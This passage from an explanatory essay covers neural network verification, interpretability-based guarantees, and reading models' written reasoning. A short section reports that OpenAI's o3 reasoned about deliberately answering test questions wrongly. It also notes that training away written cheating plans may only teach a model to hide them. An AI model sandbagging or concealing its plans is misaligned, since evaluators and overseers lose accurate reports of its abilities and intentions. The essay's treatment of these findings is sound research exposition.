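3. Split the inputs at zero. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, then $h_2$ is 0, so $y$ is between 0 and 1. If $x$ is between −1 and 0, then $h_1$ is 0, and $y$ is again between 0 and 1.

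So $y$ is at most 1 for all of the infinitely many inputs in the set. If the claim had been that $y$ never exceeds 0.9, the search would have found a counterexample, such as $x=1$, which anyone can check by running the network.

Splitting the problem into cases makes verification slow. Each hidden ReLU node either passes its value on or outputs zero, so a network with $n$ of them has up to $2^n$ combinations to consider. For 300 nodes, that is about $2\times10^{90}$.

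### Advice for avoiding collisions

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks of that size, built as a prototype for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Engineers had stored the advice in a table of over two gigabytes, then trained 45 small networks to replace it. Each network has 300 hidden nodes and takes five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side.

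Engineers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues point out that such tests can't prove the system has no faults, because a fault could lie between the tested inputs. Their program avoided checking most of the $2^{300}$ combinations of node states, because once it had fixed the states of about 10% of the nodes, the bounds often determined the rest.

The researchers checked ten properties. They proved that none of the 42 networks they examined would advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. The program ran out of time on some other properties. It also found an input on which one network's advice disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the researchers expected retraining to remove it.

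Another property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The program found violations in 35 networks. The researchers later concluded that these were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. They may well have been right, but a proof could not have established that the violations were acceptable. A team that relaxes a requirement after its system fails to meet it also needs a reason other than the failure.

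Even the successful proofs cover only the advice. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with an analysis of whether aircraft that follow the advice avoid each other. That analysis would also need facts about how aircraft turn and how accurate their sensors are.

### What verification can handle now

Katz and colleagues' program took as long as 50 hours to prove a single property of one network. At an annual competition in 2026, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property in this collection, with a limit of 116 seconds for each, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The field is still small. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*,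 and the 2026 results cover 13 tools.

In the table below, a tool settles a problem by either proving the property or finding a counterexample.

| What the network does | Parameters | Property | Settled by the best tool in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives collision-avoidance advice | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice | 186 of 186 |
| Estimates the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Estimate stays within limits or moves in the right direction | 62 of 62 |
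| Sorts small photos into 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Tiny pixel changes don't alter the label | 160 of 200 |
| Generates pictures of a car at a chosen distance | 0.5 to 68 million | The car appears at about that distance | 20 of 21 |

The organisers of the photo problems had removed the easiest ones, so the best tool would settle more than 80% of ordinary cases. The picture generators were manageable despite their size partly because they take only five input numbers. The competition's two vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, had only two or three layers and under 80,000 parameters, while large language models have many billions.

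A verifier needs a mathematical definition of the inputs and of good behaviour, and writing one may be a harder problem than size. "Another aircraft is directly ahead" is easy to define with distances and angles, but nobody can write down which grids of pixels are X-rays of infants. The picture generators have the same problem with their outputs. Since no formula defines "a car 20 metres away", the property relies on a second network's estimate of the distance. If that estimate is wrong, the picture can be bad even though the proof is valid.

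Most properties of image classifiers avoid this difficulty by starting from a real photo and covering every image whose colour values each differ from that photo's by at most a small amount. One network in the competition classified 83.5% of test photos correctly. For 66.0% of the test photos, a verifier could prove that the label would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

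This protects against tiny changes to known photos, but a new patient's X-ray differs from other patients' X-rays by more than a tiny change. The 66.0% was also measured on a sample of test photos, so predicting that the same share of new photos will have this protection requires the usual assumption that they come from the same source as the test photos.

Some of the competition's other problems allow larger changes to the input. One set uses a network that generates slanted versions of a handwritten digit. The proof covers every version that the network can produce within a certain range, but real people may slant their digits in other ways. In another set, a language model converts several rewordings of a sentence, such as a medical question, into lists of 30 numbers. The verifier then checks a small classifier on every point in a box that contains those lists, but a rewording that nobody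 thought of may fall outside the box. In both cases, the proof replaces many separate tests, but its usefulness depends on a factual claim about which inputs people will supply.

The verifiers can be wrong too. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition produced at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and one tool with a last-minute bug did so 955 times. The winner did so once, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors. Two researchers built Vibecheck in about two months with Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code. To catch tools that wrongly report a proof, the competition includes problems with known answers, some with counterexamples made deliberately hard to find. Confidence in a verifier therefore rests partly on its own test record. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that other programs can check, which would reduce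 this dependence.

Another problem is that computers round most numbers. Because of this, Katz and colleagues concede, their program couldn't guarantee its results. Ladner and colleagues report that an input very close to the limit may count as a counterexample on one computer but not on another. How a particular machine carries out the arithmetic is still a matter of fact, even though the arithmetic itself is a relation of ideas.

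### Recovering the procedure

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's weights and internal values to try to work out what procedure it follows. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues did this for a small network that had learnt to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 plus 50 gives 37.

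The network doesn't add numbers the way people do. Let $w=2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$. Its procedure is roughly:

1. Convert the numbers $a$ and $b$ into positions on a circle, using $\cos(wa)$, $\sin(wa)$, $\cos(wb)$ and $\sin(wb)$.
2. Combine them with the rule $\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$ and the matching rule for sines.
3. Give every possible answer $c$ a score based on $\cos(w(a+b-c))$.

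The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. Going round the circle gives the remainder, just as four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. With $k=1$ alone, the answers next to the right one would score 0.998, so the network adds the scores for several values of $k$ to widen the gap.

This procedure explains why the network is right about pairs of numbers that were missing from its training data. A network that had memorised its training examples could do equally well on those examples and fail on the rest. But a computer can test all 12,769 possible pairs almost immediately, so we can measure this network's accuracy without knowing the procedure.

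Explanations become more useful when there are too many inputs to try. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) studied small networks that pick the largest number in a list. There are about $10^{36}$ possible lists of 20 numbers from 0 to 63. Suppose a researcher finds that the network gives most weight to the largest number and then copies it. She can check how much more weight the network gives each number than each smaller one, using only 2,016 pairs, and then allow for anything else that might interfere.

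*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a program takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network on a given distribution. The proof uses the actual weights, so a poor explanation makes the guarantee weak but not false. Researchers can therefore judge an explanation by the strength of its guarantee.

The main obstacle is everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose 100 small unexplained effects can each move a score by up to 0.1 in either direction. If their directions are unrelated, they will typically move it by about 1 in total. But a proof has to allow for all of them pushing the same way, for a total of 10, which may exceed the difference between the right answer's score and the others. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests accepting weaker guarantees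 that cover typical cases. That might work, but it would add the assumption that the unexplained effects don't line up on the inputs that matter. The study also covered only single-layer networks on a toy task.

### Predicting a larger model's mistakes

Nobody has a comparable explanation of a large language model, but knowing part of the procedure a model follows may be enough to predict some of its mistakes. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*.

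One task was to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Earlier research had found that such models work out whether the right name came first or second in the sentence. The method uses this as follows:

1. On ordinary sentences, find the part of the model's internal state that represents "first" or "second".
2. Give the model an unfamiliar sentence and record that part of its state.
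3. Copy the recorded part into the model while it processes other sentences that it is known to complete correctly.
4. See whether its answers change as they should. If the copied part represents "first", the model should now give the first name in each of those sentences.
5. If it does, predict that the model's answer to the unfamiliar sentence is correct.

When the researchers used names from another language, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. The method distinguished the model's right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.997. The model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its answer, had an AUC of only 0.767. Across five tasks and ten kinds of change, including spelling mistakes and a different currency sign, the method gave the best predictions in eight.

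Other ways of using the model's internal state did worse. One common technique trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the internal state whether an answer will be right. A probe applied at the end of the prompt had an AUC of 0.822 on ordinary sentences but 0.444 on rephrased ones, which is worse than guessing. Huang and colleagues found many internal features that predicted correctness on ordinary inputs, but very few still did on changed ones. Those few were mostly features that the model used to produce its answer. A probe can therefore learn a shortcut, just as an X-ray model can learn to detect chest drains.

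Partial knowledge also limits the successful method. On ordinary questions from a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it did slightly worse than the model's confidence (0.785 against 0.810). The researchers suspect this is because questions about law and algebra have little in common except their format, so the part of the procedure they know is a small part of what the model does.

The changes in these experiments were also modest. Giving prices in lira, for example, doesn't change the right procedure. The method also needs the new input before it can predict anything, so a developer can't use it to estimate how often the model will fail next year. It is better suited to flagging doubtful answers during use, which could help determine when a system should refuse to answer.

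### Reasoning that a model writes down

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is much easier to read than weights are to interpret, and it can reveal things that the answers don't. For example, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should deliberately answer test questions incorrectly. A tester who saw only the wrong answers might have concluded that it didn't know the right ones.

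But the written reasoning is also an output, and it may not match the procedure that produces the answer. The small models trained on letter puzzles sometimes wrote wrong steps followed by the right answer. A tester can check for a mismatch by changing one written step and letting the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same, that step probably didn't matter. If the answer changes, the step did matter, but the model may also have relied on something it didn't write down.

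Developers can also damage this evidence by accident. Suppose they find sentences in which a model plans to cheat, and train it until such sentences disappear. The model may have learned not to plan to cheat, or only not to write the plan down, and more text without such sentences won't show which.

The main advantage of written reasoning is that a model produces it for new inputs too. If an agent meets a situation that no test contained, a person can read its reasoning before allowing it to act. That person doesn't have to predict the agent's behaviour from the test record, but still has to rely on that record to predict that the reasoning will be as informative in unfamiliar situations as it was in the tests.

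### Do interpretations rest on tests too?

Interpretations of large models usually rest on tested inputs. Huang and colleagues found the part of a model that represents "first" or "second" by trying changes on a sample of sentences. The claim that the model uses the same part for other sentences is a prediction from those trials, so Hume's question applies to it too.

The interpreter is still in a better position than Hume's bread-eater, who can't check whether the hidden nature of bread has changed. A developer can compare two files of weights to confirm that the network hasn't changed since the tests. But different parts of the network may matter on new inputs. If GPT-4o's training on poisoned fish recipes created a part that responds to fish, a researcher who studied the model only on questions about money and road trips might never see that part active.

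The proofs about picking the largest number avoid this problem, because they cover every possible list. For larger networks, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to prove that a finding about how a network processes one input also holds for every input in a small neighbourhood around it. The study tried this on the first two layers of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, using five sample inputs. Like the proofs about photos, these results cover only inputs close to the ones somebody chose.

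Even an interpretation that rests on tests can reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a researcher finds, using adults' X-rays, that an internal value in the hospital's software follows the width of the heart relative to the chest, and that changing this value changes the verdict. Before anyone uses the software on infants, she can check whether the value still does so in their X-rays, much as Steel compares rats and humans at the stages where they are likely to differ. She would still need images of infants, but a few dozen might be enough to show that the value doesn't follow the heart's relative width in them.
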